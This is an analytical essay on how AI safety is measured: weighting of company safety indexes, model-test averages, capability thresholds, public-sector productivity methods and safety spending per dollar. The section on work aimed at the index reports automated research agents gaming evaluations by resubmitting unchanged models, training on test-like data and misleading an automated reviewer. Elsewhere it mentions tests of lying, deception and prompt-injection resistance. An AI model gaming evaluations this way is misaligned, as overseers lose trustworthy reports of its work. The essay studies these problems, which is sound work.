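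A company's grade can differ greatly from its model's test scores. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6 averaged 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford. This was the highest average of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.96. But Alibaba Cloud came sixth overall with a D-, because it has published no safety framework and got an F in both risk assessment and existential safety. Meta came fourth, although none of the four sets of tests had results for its model, Muse Spark.

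This makes sense for an index of company conduct. Good practices may prevent harms that no current test would catch, and a company with a well-behaved model this year may have no plan for a more dangerous one next year. But the total doesn't measure the properties of released systems, so a company can raise it by publishing a whistleblowing policy, without changing any model.

Two of the information-sharing indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists agree that it is safe. Both may reflect a company's attitude to safety, but they also reward cooperation with the index's publisher.

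### Recalculating the ranking

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* includes numerical scores for every domain, so anyone can recalculate the totals with different weights. If we think current harms should count twice as much as each other domain, we can add up a company's six scores, add its current-harms score again, and divide by seven.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Published total | Harms doubled |
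|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.18 | 2.43 | 2.65 | 1.22 | 2.82 | 3.74 | 2.67 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | 3.00 | 1.77 | 2.55 | 1.00 | 2.54 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 2.23 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.68 | 2.10 | 2.45 | 1.15 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.18 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Z.ai | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
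| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.74 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

xAI's six domain scores add up to 7.05. Counting its current harms score of 0.57 twice gives 7.62, and dividing by seven gives 1.09. Doubling the weight moves xAI from fourth place to seventh and Meta from sixth to fourth. Meta would overtake xAI even with a smaller increase, once current harms has about 24% of the weight, compared with 17% in the published index, if the other five domains share the rest equally.

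Leaving out information sharing also puts Meta fourth, with a score of 1.15 to xAI's 0.97. Omitting it is a reasonable alternative for someone who cares more about what companies do than what they disclose.

The top of the ranking depends much less on the weights. Anthropic had the highest score in all six domains, so it comes first under any weights. The top three companies each outscored the other five in every domain, so no weights can put xAI or Meta above Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind can overtake OpenAI, however, because it scored higher in current harms and existential safety. If the other five domains share the remaining weight equally, this happens when current harms has more than 51% of the weight or existential safety has more than 67%.

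The December results support two groups of companies, with Anthropic leading the upper one. They give little support for the order within the lower group, where fourth and eighth place are only 0.2 points apart. In December the institute required at least three experts for each domain. If one of three experts changed a single grade by a full letter, the company's total would move by 0.06, more than the 0.02 gap between Z.ai and Meta.

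The July edition gives only letters for the domains, but we can still put limits on the result. The published total is the average of six domains, so doubling current harms gives

$$T' = \frac{6T + g_{\text{harms}}}{7}$$

All 48 domain letters in the December edition follow the rounding-down rule. If the July letters do too, xAI's F in current harms means a score from 0 up to 0.7. Its published total was 0.65, so its new total would be between 0.56 and 0.66. DeepSeek had a total of 0.47 and a D- in current harms, which covers 0.7 up to 1.0, so its new total would be between 0.50 and 0.55, still behind xAI's.

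Repeating this for all nine companies shows that only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, with published totals of 0.88 and 0.87, could change places. The July ranking is less sensitive to this weight than the December one, mainly because the lower-ranked companies' totals are further apart.

### Comparing one edition with the next

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
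| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the news outlet reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Doubling one weight in the December data produces exactly the same changes of rank for those two companies, with no change in anyone's behaviour. OpenAI's lower letter means even less, because its total fell by only 0.03. (The July report's main table gives OpenAI a C, though a paragraph beside it still says C+.)

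Some companies' totals changed by more, but the method had also changed. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators to current harms, on major safety incidents and military use. Two of the December panel's eight experts left and one new expert joined. The companies had also released new models. Meta answered the survey only in July, and xAI only in December.

xAI's total score fell by 0.52. The new indicators can account for at most 0.10 of that, because its current-harms score was only 0.57 in December and could not fall below zero. Most of the fall must therefore have come from domains whose indicators did not change. This could reflect worse safety practices, but missing survey answers or stricter grading could also have contributed.

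DeepSeek's grades suggest that grading may have become stricter. In December the institute recommended that DeepSeek establish and publish a basic risk-assessment process, and in July it found little or nothing to assess. DeepSeek's risk-assessment grade still fell from D to F. The institute describes its standards as absolute, but an A in risk assessment requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so a company that repeated the same tests every year could lose marks as testing methods improved.

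The institute keeps most indicators stable so that readers can follow changes over time. It could also publish the average grades of the six experts who served on both panels, on the same principle as a matched-model index. That would remove the effect of changing the panel, though the same experts can still become stricter.

### The publisher's limits and revisions

The Future of Life Institute bases its index mostly on public information and can't independently verify companies' claims, so a secretive company can look the same as one with poor practices. The index also omits some important safeguards, such as spending on security against model theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

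One of the institute's reviewers objected that the current-harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agreed, and now advises readers to treat benchmark results as a minimum. It says its evidence probably understates harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots, and it plans to cover more of them.

The institute has also tried to reduce bias against Chinese companies, which operate under more binding rules and make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones. Since December, the experts have received a summary of the relevant Chinese rules with each domain. But the institute hasn't given a numerical reason for weighting the six domains equally, nor has it published results under other weights.

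### Averages of model tests

One indicator in the July edition is itself a composite index of model behaviour. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs six tests on each model and takes a plain average of the results. Lower scores are better. The scores below are for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in May 2026.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI agents, including planted instructions | 44.5 | 41.5 |
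| Hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 |
| Miscalibrated confidence on a hard exam | 28.1 | 41.9 |
| Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 |
| Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Harmful actions in text adventures | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 |

This is closer to the index we want than the company grades are, since it includes tests of robustness, honesty and misuse resistance. But it doesn't separately test whether models answer harmless requests. The Future of Life Institute describes the virology measure as a refusal rate, but a lower score counts as better in the average, so the figures are presumably the share of hazardous questions that a model answered.

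The average weights all six tests equally, so a six-point improvement on hazardous virology makes up for being six points worse on lying under pressure. GPT-5.5 did better on three of the six tests, and nearly all of Opus 4.7's lead comes from virology. Without that test, the averages are almost tied at 33.3 and 33.9. An expert in biological weapons might give virology even more weight, while someone choosing a model for bookkeeping might ignore it.

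Missing results also make the averages less comparable, even within one edition. Qwen3.6 has no score for attacks on agents, so its average of 56.3, which ranks fifth of eight, covers only five tests. It would have come fourth with the best model's score on the missing test and seventh with the worst model's.

The HELM Safety results have a more puzzling gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a published average of 0.87, but its scores on the five tests average 0.70. The published figure matches the average without BBQ, the test of social bias, on which Gemini scored 0.00. The zero may come from a failed test run, in which case leaving it out is sensible. But including it would move Gemini from a tie for fourth to seventh of eight, so a note on the calculation would help readers.

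Comparisons over time have the same weakness, because a new test or a different treatment of missing results would change the average even if the models stayed the same.

### The EuroSafeAI Alignment Index

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* rates 17 models on four dimensions of political and social behaviour. EuroSafeAI, a research group, takes its criteria partly from the EU's AI Act and European human rights law.

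The human rights test has 1,152 artificial scenarios in eight languages in which models must weigh rights against other aims, according to EuroSafeAI's *Research Line*. EuroSafeAI says the democracy test combines a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes with questions about political leaders and role models. The historical accuracy test uses 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual account and a revisionist one. The fourth dimension measures how well models resist requests for help with harms such as propaganda and surveillance.

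Each dimension has a score from 0 to 100, and EuroSafeAI says it gives all four equal weight. But the results table shows only three dimension scores for each model, and all 17 overall scores equal the average of those three. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scores 74, 100 and 68, and 81 overall. The missing dimension appears to be historical accuracy, because a EuroSafeAI certificate lists it as "undefined" for DeepSeek V3.2, though it still assigns a D.

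The missing dimension could make a large difference. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 73 overall on three dimensions, but its score on all four could be anywhere from 55 to 80, depending on its historical accuracy. Scores in the published table range only from 60 to 81. A separate EuroSafeAI certificate gives Llama 4 Maverick a historical accuracy score of 92.15, so an average of all its scores wouldn't be comparable with the three-dimension averages in the table.

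Raising the overall score by one point takes a four-point gain on any single dimension if all four count, or a three-point gain in the current table. Either way, a one-point gain in support for democracy offsets a one-point loss in resistance to propaganda, but the two scores come from such different tests that it is hard to say how to interpret this equivalence.

The scores also vary much more on some dimensions than on others. The third column, which matches the democracy score on DeepSeek's certificate, runs only from 62 to 71, so it has little influence on the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both score 100 in one column and 68 in another. Sonnet's five-point overall lead comes entirely from the first column, apparently human rights, where it scores 74 and GPT-5.5 scores 59.

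EuroSafeAI calls its data preliminary and expects to revise the methods and results. It dates the last update to the first quarter of 2026, but the table includes DeepSeek V4, which came out after that quarter ended. Without a version number and date for each score, readers can't tell whether a later change in a score reflects a different model or a different test.

### Thresholds in system cards

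A system card is a laboratory's description of a new model and its safety tests. The Future of Life Institute summarises how system cards and related reports treat dangerous capabilities. The leading American laboratories generally compare each danger with its own threshold instead of averaging the dangers together.

OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as "High" but below "Critical" for both biological and cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the more serious level above it. Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as "high" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

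A small change in a test score affects these ratings only if it helps move the model across a threshold, and a good result on cyberattacks can't offset a bad one on biological weapons. The labels aren't comparable between companies, because OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while Meta's final rating describes the risk left after safeguards. A model that Meta rates "moderate" may therefore be as capable of causing harm as one that OpenAI rates "High".

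The underlying tests can also stop being useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one set of hacking tests on the first attempt, and Anthropic said the newest models had reached the ceiling on nearly all tests of this type. A more dangerous successor could get almost the same score, so Anthropic is looking for new measures. Once it adopts them, the old and new scores will be comparable only if some models take both sets of tests.

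## Calculating safety per dollar

Safety per dollar is the amount of safety output divided by its cost. We can't use market prices to measure that amount. Statisticians have the same problem with state schools and public hospitals, which don't charge for most of what they do, and the methods statisticians use there are the closest existing model for a safety index.

### Output that nobody sells

Governments used to measure their services by what went into them. A health service that hired 5% more staff counted as producing 5% more health care. In *How to Measure Government Productivity*, ab Iorwerth (2006) points out that this fixed measured productivity growth at zero for the whole government sector. Measuring AI safety output by spending would have the same effect, because measured safety per dollar would never change.

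The UK began counting public output directly in 1998, and in 2003 its National Statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review the methods. *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005) recommended ways to measure what public services deliver. Patterson, who followed up the review, reports that the resulting improvements to the methods added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to the growth of government output between 1995 and 2005.

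The Office for National Statistics (ONS) still builds on Atkinson's recommendations. For health care, it counts treatments of each type and weights them by their average cost:

$$\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}} = \frac{\sum_i a_{i,t}\,u_{i,t-1}}{\sum_i a_{i,t-1}\,u_{i,t-1}}$$

Here $I_t$ is the output index in year $t$, $a_{i,t}$ is the number of treatments of type $i$, and $u_{i,t-1}$ is the average cost of one such treatment in the previous year. This is a Laspeyres quantity index that uses costs in place of prices. HFMA's *Reference cost data published* gives average costs in English hospitals in 2016/17 of £738 for a day case and £3,684 for a planned inpatient stay. With those weights, one more inpatient stay would add about as much to output as five more day cases.

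The ONS then adjusts the count for quality, using survival rates, health gains from hospital procedures, waiting times, patients' experience and family doctors' results under an incentive scheme. In England, the unadjusted count rose by 4.0% in the financial year ending in 2024, according to the ONS. Quality improvements raised output growth to 4.7%. Inputs, such as staff and equipment, grew by 3.2%, so productivity rose by about 1.5%:

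$$\frac{1.047}{1.032} \approx 1.015$$

Without the quality adjustment, productivity growth would have been about 0.8%. The adjustment can also turn measured growth into a decline. The output of UK courts, prisons, probation and fire services rose 2.9% in 2023 before adjustment, but fell 4.7% after the ONS allowed for longer court delays and more reoffending.

A small overall quality adjustment can hide large movements in opposite directions. *Productivity of the English NHS* puts health care output growth in 2022/23 at 2.32% before quality adjustment and 2.42% with an extended set of quality measures. Life expectancy and waiting times raised the figure, while survival rates and patients' reports of their own health lowered it.

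Outcomes also depend on things the service doesn't control. The Productivity Institute gives the example of education, where home life and motivation affect pupils' results. Similarly, the amount of AI-assisted fraud depends partly on whether banks telephone customers before large transfers.

The ONS still assumes that output equals inputs for services such as defence, which make up about a third of public service output. It also warns that its productivity figures don't measure value for money, because they don't show whether the government paid the lowest possible price for its inputs or achieved everything it wanted.

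### What cost weights assume

Cost weights use resource cost as a proxy for value to users, so a service that costs five times as much is treated as five times as valuable. This would be reasonable if managers had already moved money between services until the last pound spent on each did equal good, but nobody has done this for AI safety.

The assumption causes problems when someone finds a cheaper way to get the same result. Suppose a hospital does 100 knee replacements a year and moves 20 of them from inpatient stays to day surgery. The table uses the average costs above, although those averages cover different mixes of patients.

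| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient operations | 60 | 40 |
| Day-surgery operations | 40 | 60 |
| Total cost | £250,560 | £191,640 |
| Output index, separate cost weights | 100 | 76 |
| Output index, one weight for both | 100 | 100 |

With separate weights, output and cost both fall by 24%, so productivity doesn't change. With one weight for both kinds of surgery, productivity rises by 31%. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) calls this kind of fall in output "obviously erroneous". The ONS now gives many equivalent treatments the same weight however the hospital provides them.

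The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a laboratory replaces a $4 million team of paid attackers with a $1 million automated search that finds the same weaknesses. If an index treats the two as different activities and weights each by its cost, the laboratory's measured safety output falls by 75%.

Cost weights also undervalue prevention. Screening and stop-smoking services are cheap, so they get little weight, but their value lies in the illnesses they prevent. The review proposed other ways to weight them, which the ONS could not yet apply at the time. This undervaluation matters more for AI safety than for health care, because nearly all AI safety work is prevention.

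### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has estimated how much research various programmes generate per dollar, measured in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make AI systems fail.

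Other work counts for more or less than this. CAIS gives a scientist's year a weight of 1, a professor's 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's 0.1. A topic that CAIS considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness counts ten times as much, and each year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%. For one participant, the total is

$$Q = e\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,s(t)\,dt$$

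where $e$ is the weight for the type of researcher and $a$ is ability. Over a 60-year period, $h$ is the share of a full working year spent on research, $r$ is the relevance of the topic, $p$ is productivity relative to the researcher's peak, $d$ is the discount for delay, and $s$ is the chance of still working in AI. CAIS calculates the total with and without a programme, and divides the difference by the programme's cost.

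| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
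| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event's figure is about 6,000 times the fellowship's. Most of this gap comes from the cost per person, which was about $15 for the social event and, based on CAIS's figures, roughly $80,000 for the fellowship. Before any weighting for ability, topic or career stage, the social event leads by a factor of about 2,300. The weights for researcher type, ability and topic reduce that factor to about 1,200.

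The remaining adjustments, mainly the discount for delay, widen the gap again. Fellows are still at school, so most of their research is many years away. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a research year eight years from now counts as 0.17 of one today. These adjustments divide the fellowship's estimate by about 70 and the social event's by about 14.

The social event's high score also depends on CAIS's assumption that attending moves people very slightly towards more relevant topics. With hundreds of guests, some of them professors who each count as ten scientists, this small change adds up to 150 research years. If the real change were a tenth as large, the estimate would fall to 2,900 research years per $1 million, and the difference would be very hard to detect from what the guests worked on later.

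A funder also could not buy 29,000 research years by spending $1 million on social events. The estimate is for one $5,200 event, and CAIS expects social events to scale much less well than workshops or prizes. Later events would presumably attract many of the same people.

Topic weights matter just as much. CAIS also estimated that a slightly cheaper prize competition on a topic ten times as relevant would yield 9,900 research years per $1 million instead of 390. It calls its assumptions rough first guesses, and says the estimated impact of a student programme could differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible views of which topics matter.

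People also disagree about the discount rate. CAIS argues that early work has more influence because new research fields often grow exponentially. Others think the best safety research will need more advanced models that don't exist yet. Someone who values research 20% more with each year of delay would give up one research year today for 0.23 of a year eight years from now, while CAIS would want six. The choice of discount rate can change whether student or professional programmes look more cost-effective.

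Even with perfect weights, the unit would measure adjusted effort. The scientist in the table works for one year but counts as 84 research years, because CAIS assumes the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant, then makes small deductions for timing and productivity. The total would be the same even if the scientist discovered nothing. Research years per dollar are useful for comparing ways to recruit researchers, but they don't measure whether research has become more productive. They also assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

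### How the scale changes the trend

Test results are closer to what we want from safety research, but the better buy depends on the scale, as in the earlier comparison of assistants that resist 90%, 95% and 99% of planted instructions. The trend in safety per dollar also depends on the scale. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year and raises the share of planted instructions its assistant resists from 90% to 95% in the first year and to 99% in the second.

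| Measure of output | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Change in output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| Log odds of passing | 0.75 | 1.65 | +121% |
| Halvings of the failure rate | 1 | 2.32 | +132% |
| Average attempts an attacker needs | 10 | 80 | +700% |

The two gains in log odds are $\ln(95/5) - \ln(90/10)$ and $\ln(99/1) - \ln(95/5)$. The last row assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, so an attacker needs on average 10 attempts at a 10% failure rate, 20 at 5%, and 100 at 1%.

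The right scale depends on how attacks cause harm. Suppose criminals send one planted instruction to each of a million users. The first $10 million cuts successful attacks from 100,000 a year to 50,000, and the second cuts them to 10,000. The first prevents 50,000 thefts a year and the second prevents 40,000, so percentage points give the right trend.

Now suppose a spy can make 100 attempts against a single company and needs only one success. The chance of at least one success is 99.997% at the start, 99.4% after the first year and 63% after the second. The first $10 million barely reduced this risk, while the second reduced it by about 36 percentage points. An index that covers both kinds of attack has to combine two measures of output, even though they come from the same test.

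### Dividing by the right cost

The cost must cover the same work as the output. In adult social care, the spending data for 2023 didn't match the output data, so the ONS set input growth equal to unadjusted output growth until it could resolve the mismatch. Dividing improvements in companies' models by charitable grants would cause a similar problem, because the companies pay for much of the work themselves.

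Companies often do safety and capability work in the same training run. Suppose a run that improves both costs $20 million, while a run for capability alone would cost $17 million and a run for safety alone would cost $8 million. If the combined run raises a safety pass rate by five percentage points, there are at least three defensible ways to calculate the safety gain per dollar.

| Cost assigned to safety | Amount | Points gained per $1 million |
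|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of including safety | $3 million | 1.67 |
| Share in proportion to the separate costs | $6.4 million | 0.78 |
| Full cost of a separate safety run | $8 million | 0.63 |

The extra cost of safety is the right number for deciding whether to include safety in a run that will happen anyway, but it doesn't work for dividing up a whole budget. The extra cost of capability is $12 million, so adding the two extra costs leaves $5 million of the bill unassigned. A proportional split assigns the full bill but depends on guesses about runs that never took place.

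Statisticians also have to split shared costs. The ONS had only a combined figure for some capital costs of the police and immigration services, so it divided that figure using a related series from the national accounts. An AI company could divide its shared costs by staff hours or computing time. It should use the same rule every year, because switching from the full cost of a separate run to the extra cost would multiply measured safety per dollar by 2.7 even if the work stayed the same.

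### When research labour gets cheaper

A funder can calculate how much output each dollar buys by dividing output by spending, adjusted for general inflation. To tell whether researchers are working more effectively, the funder also needs a deflator for research inputs. This second calculation is becoming difficult because AI agents now do some of the research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent roughly $4 an hour on each AI agent. At these rates, $1 million buys about 6,700 human hours or 250,000 agent hours. If a laboratory spent the $1 million on agents instead of people and its safety output doubled, output per dollar would double while output per hour fell by about 95%.

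An agent's hour and a person's hour are different products, so we need a quality adjustment here too. Measured productivity then depends heavily on the price index we choose for AI services. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million on wages and $5 million on AI services in each of two years, wage rates stay the same, and safety output rises by 50%. Output per dollar also rises by 50%, whichever index we use. If AI prices fall by 40%, as in Zhu's hedonic index, productivity rises by about 13%. If they fall by a factor of 16, as in Korinek and McKelvey's index, productivity falls by 82%.

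The published hourly costs also don't form a consistent price series, because they cover different expenses. Anthropic reports that an earlier study, in April 2026, used 800 hours of automated research at $22 an hour. That figure includes the cost of training models, while the $4 in August covers only the cost of running the agents. The apparent fall of more than 80% in four months is therefore not a like-for-like price change.

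### Linking one year to the next

Newer models have outgrown other tests besides Anthropic's hacking tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about the latest models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks.

When testers replace such a test, they can link the old and new scores by running some systems on both tests. Suppose two assistants score 95% and 98% on an old test of planted instructions, and 30% and 60% on a harder new one. In log odds, the gap between them is 0.95 on the old test and 1.25 on the new one, so each unit on the new test corresponds to about 0.76 units on the old. If a third assistant scores 80% on the new test, we can estimate that it would have scored about 99.0% on the old one.

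This link is fragile because the old test is nearly saturated. On a 200-question test, the 98% score would mean four failures. With three failures instead, the linked estimate of the third assistant's improvement over the second would be 31% higher. Testers should introduce the new test while the old one still separates systems clearly, and use many more than two systems to link them.

Output can also rise because a new threat has appeared. In 2020 the ONS added testing, contact tracing and vaccination for COVID-19 to its measure of health care. Those services were a real addition to output, but they existed because people faced a new disease, so the increase didn't mean that people were healthier.

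Suppose an assistant resists 90% of attacks in each of three categories, and then a fourth kind of attack appears that it resists only 20% of the time. The plain average falls from 90% to 72.5%. A year later, its developer has raised its resistance to the new attack to 60%, which brings the average to 82.5%. If we link the two versions of the index so that adding the new test causes no drop, the index rises by 14% over the whole period. This linked index tracks the output of safety work. The plain average, which tracks how well protected the user is, remains below its original 90%.

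Quality data are sometimes missing or incomplete. Only 18 councils took part in a survey of English social care during the pandemic, compared with up to 151 in a normal year. The ONS compared those 18 councils' results with their results in the years before and after, as in a matched-model index. When comparable results for further education were unavailable, it held the quality measure constant. Both methods could fill gaps in a safety index, but holding a score constant assumes that nothing changed, so readers should be able to see where this was done.

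### What automated researchers add to the question

Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers comes close to a direct measurement of safety per dollar. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to planted instructions. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five tests. The basic unit was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

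$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{starting score}}$$

The agents made progress on all ten failures while largely preserving general ability, and the leading methods beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen. For deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

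As a rough estimate, five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost at most $960, or about $11 per percentage point of the deception gap. One human idea took up to eight hours at $150 an hour, so it cost up to $1,200, or $60 per point. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated method was the best of roughly 150.

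These prices also leave out the cost of chips and of building the tests. If the tests cost $50,000, the automated price rises from $11 to about $600 a point and the human price from $60 to about $2,560. The human method still appears to cost more than four times as much, but neither set of prices would be safe to publish as the price of reducing deception. Comparisons between two methods on the same test are much more reliable than absolute prices.

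Combining all ten results into one figure would add little. The study examined one to three failures in each of five small models, so the total wouldn't describe any actual system. It would also hide which failures improved. In this unit, a rise from 90% to 95% counts the same as a rise from 20% to 60%, because both close half of the gap to 100%.

A combined score becomes more useful when fixing one problem can make another worse. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined score for all ten failures. They rejected any method that significantly worsened any one failure, which limited the trade-offs the agent could make. The best method reached 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

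### Work aimed at the index

Once money depends on an index, people have a reason to raise the number in ways that don't help anyone. Even without deliberate cheating, a poor choice of unit can reward the wrong thing. The ONS counts extra hospital activity when a patient moves from one consultant to another during a stay, whereas the University of York counts the whole stay once. Until recently, measured output in some years also included days in hospital beyond the expected stay, which could result from complications. A safety index that counted papers or incident investigations would have the same weakness, because researchers could split one paper into three, and more accidents would lead to more investigations.

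Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the test, and eight involved misleading the automated reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported result.

Resubmitting the same model can raise its score because scores include random error. If that error has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of ten attempts will score about three points above the model's true level. A fresh test of the winner removes this advantage. Honest work needs the same correction when someone picks the best of 150 methods, because the top score is partly due to luck.

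Hidden tests offer further protection. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one benchmark didn't generalise, so they used several tests for each failure, kept another test secret, and checked the best methods with conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. An index maker could publish the gains on public and hidden tests side by side. If a model improved by 20 points on the public test and 5 on a hidden test of similar difficulty, the 5 points would be the better estimate of safety output.

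Chen and colleagues warn that even a secret test misses new or rare failures that have no benchmark. They didn't check whether their improvements last through extensive further training.

### Who could judge the research

Much safety research has no score to improve. A forecast of how future systems might fail could be very valuable, but someone has to judge its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

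Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among judgments they made with strong confidence.

If every comparison has a right answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability $p$, two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

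$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.53 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.62$$

A majority vote of nine such researchers would be right about 78% of the time. Panels could therefore be useful even when individual experts disagree, though less so if the experts share blind spots. Some comparisons may also have no right answer.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Human agreement on these was an estimated 77%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points, so the best model was only narrowly distinguishable from guessing. The 77% also overstates how often people would agree on real funding decisions, because the benchmark leaves out the close calls a funder would face.

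The researchers and the model might both do better with more time. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model used few tokens and had no web search. Finished research may also be easier to judge than a proposal. But calculating quality-adjusted research years requires someone to say that one topic is worth 10 or 100 times as much as another, and experts who often disagree about which of two proposals is better are unlikely to agree on that.

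One option is to count hard-to-measure work at cost, as the ONS does. Suppose 60% of a safety budget pays for work with good tests, and its output per dollar rises by 30%. The other 40% pays for forecasts and theory, whose output per dollar is assumed constant. Total output per dollar then rises by 18%. If the funder moved the whole budget into the tested work and its output per dollar kept rising at the same rate, measured growth would rise to 30%, even if the abandoned forecasts had been worth more.
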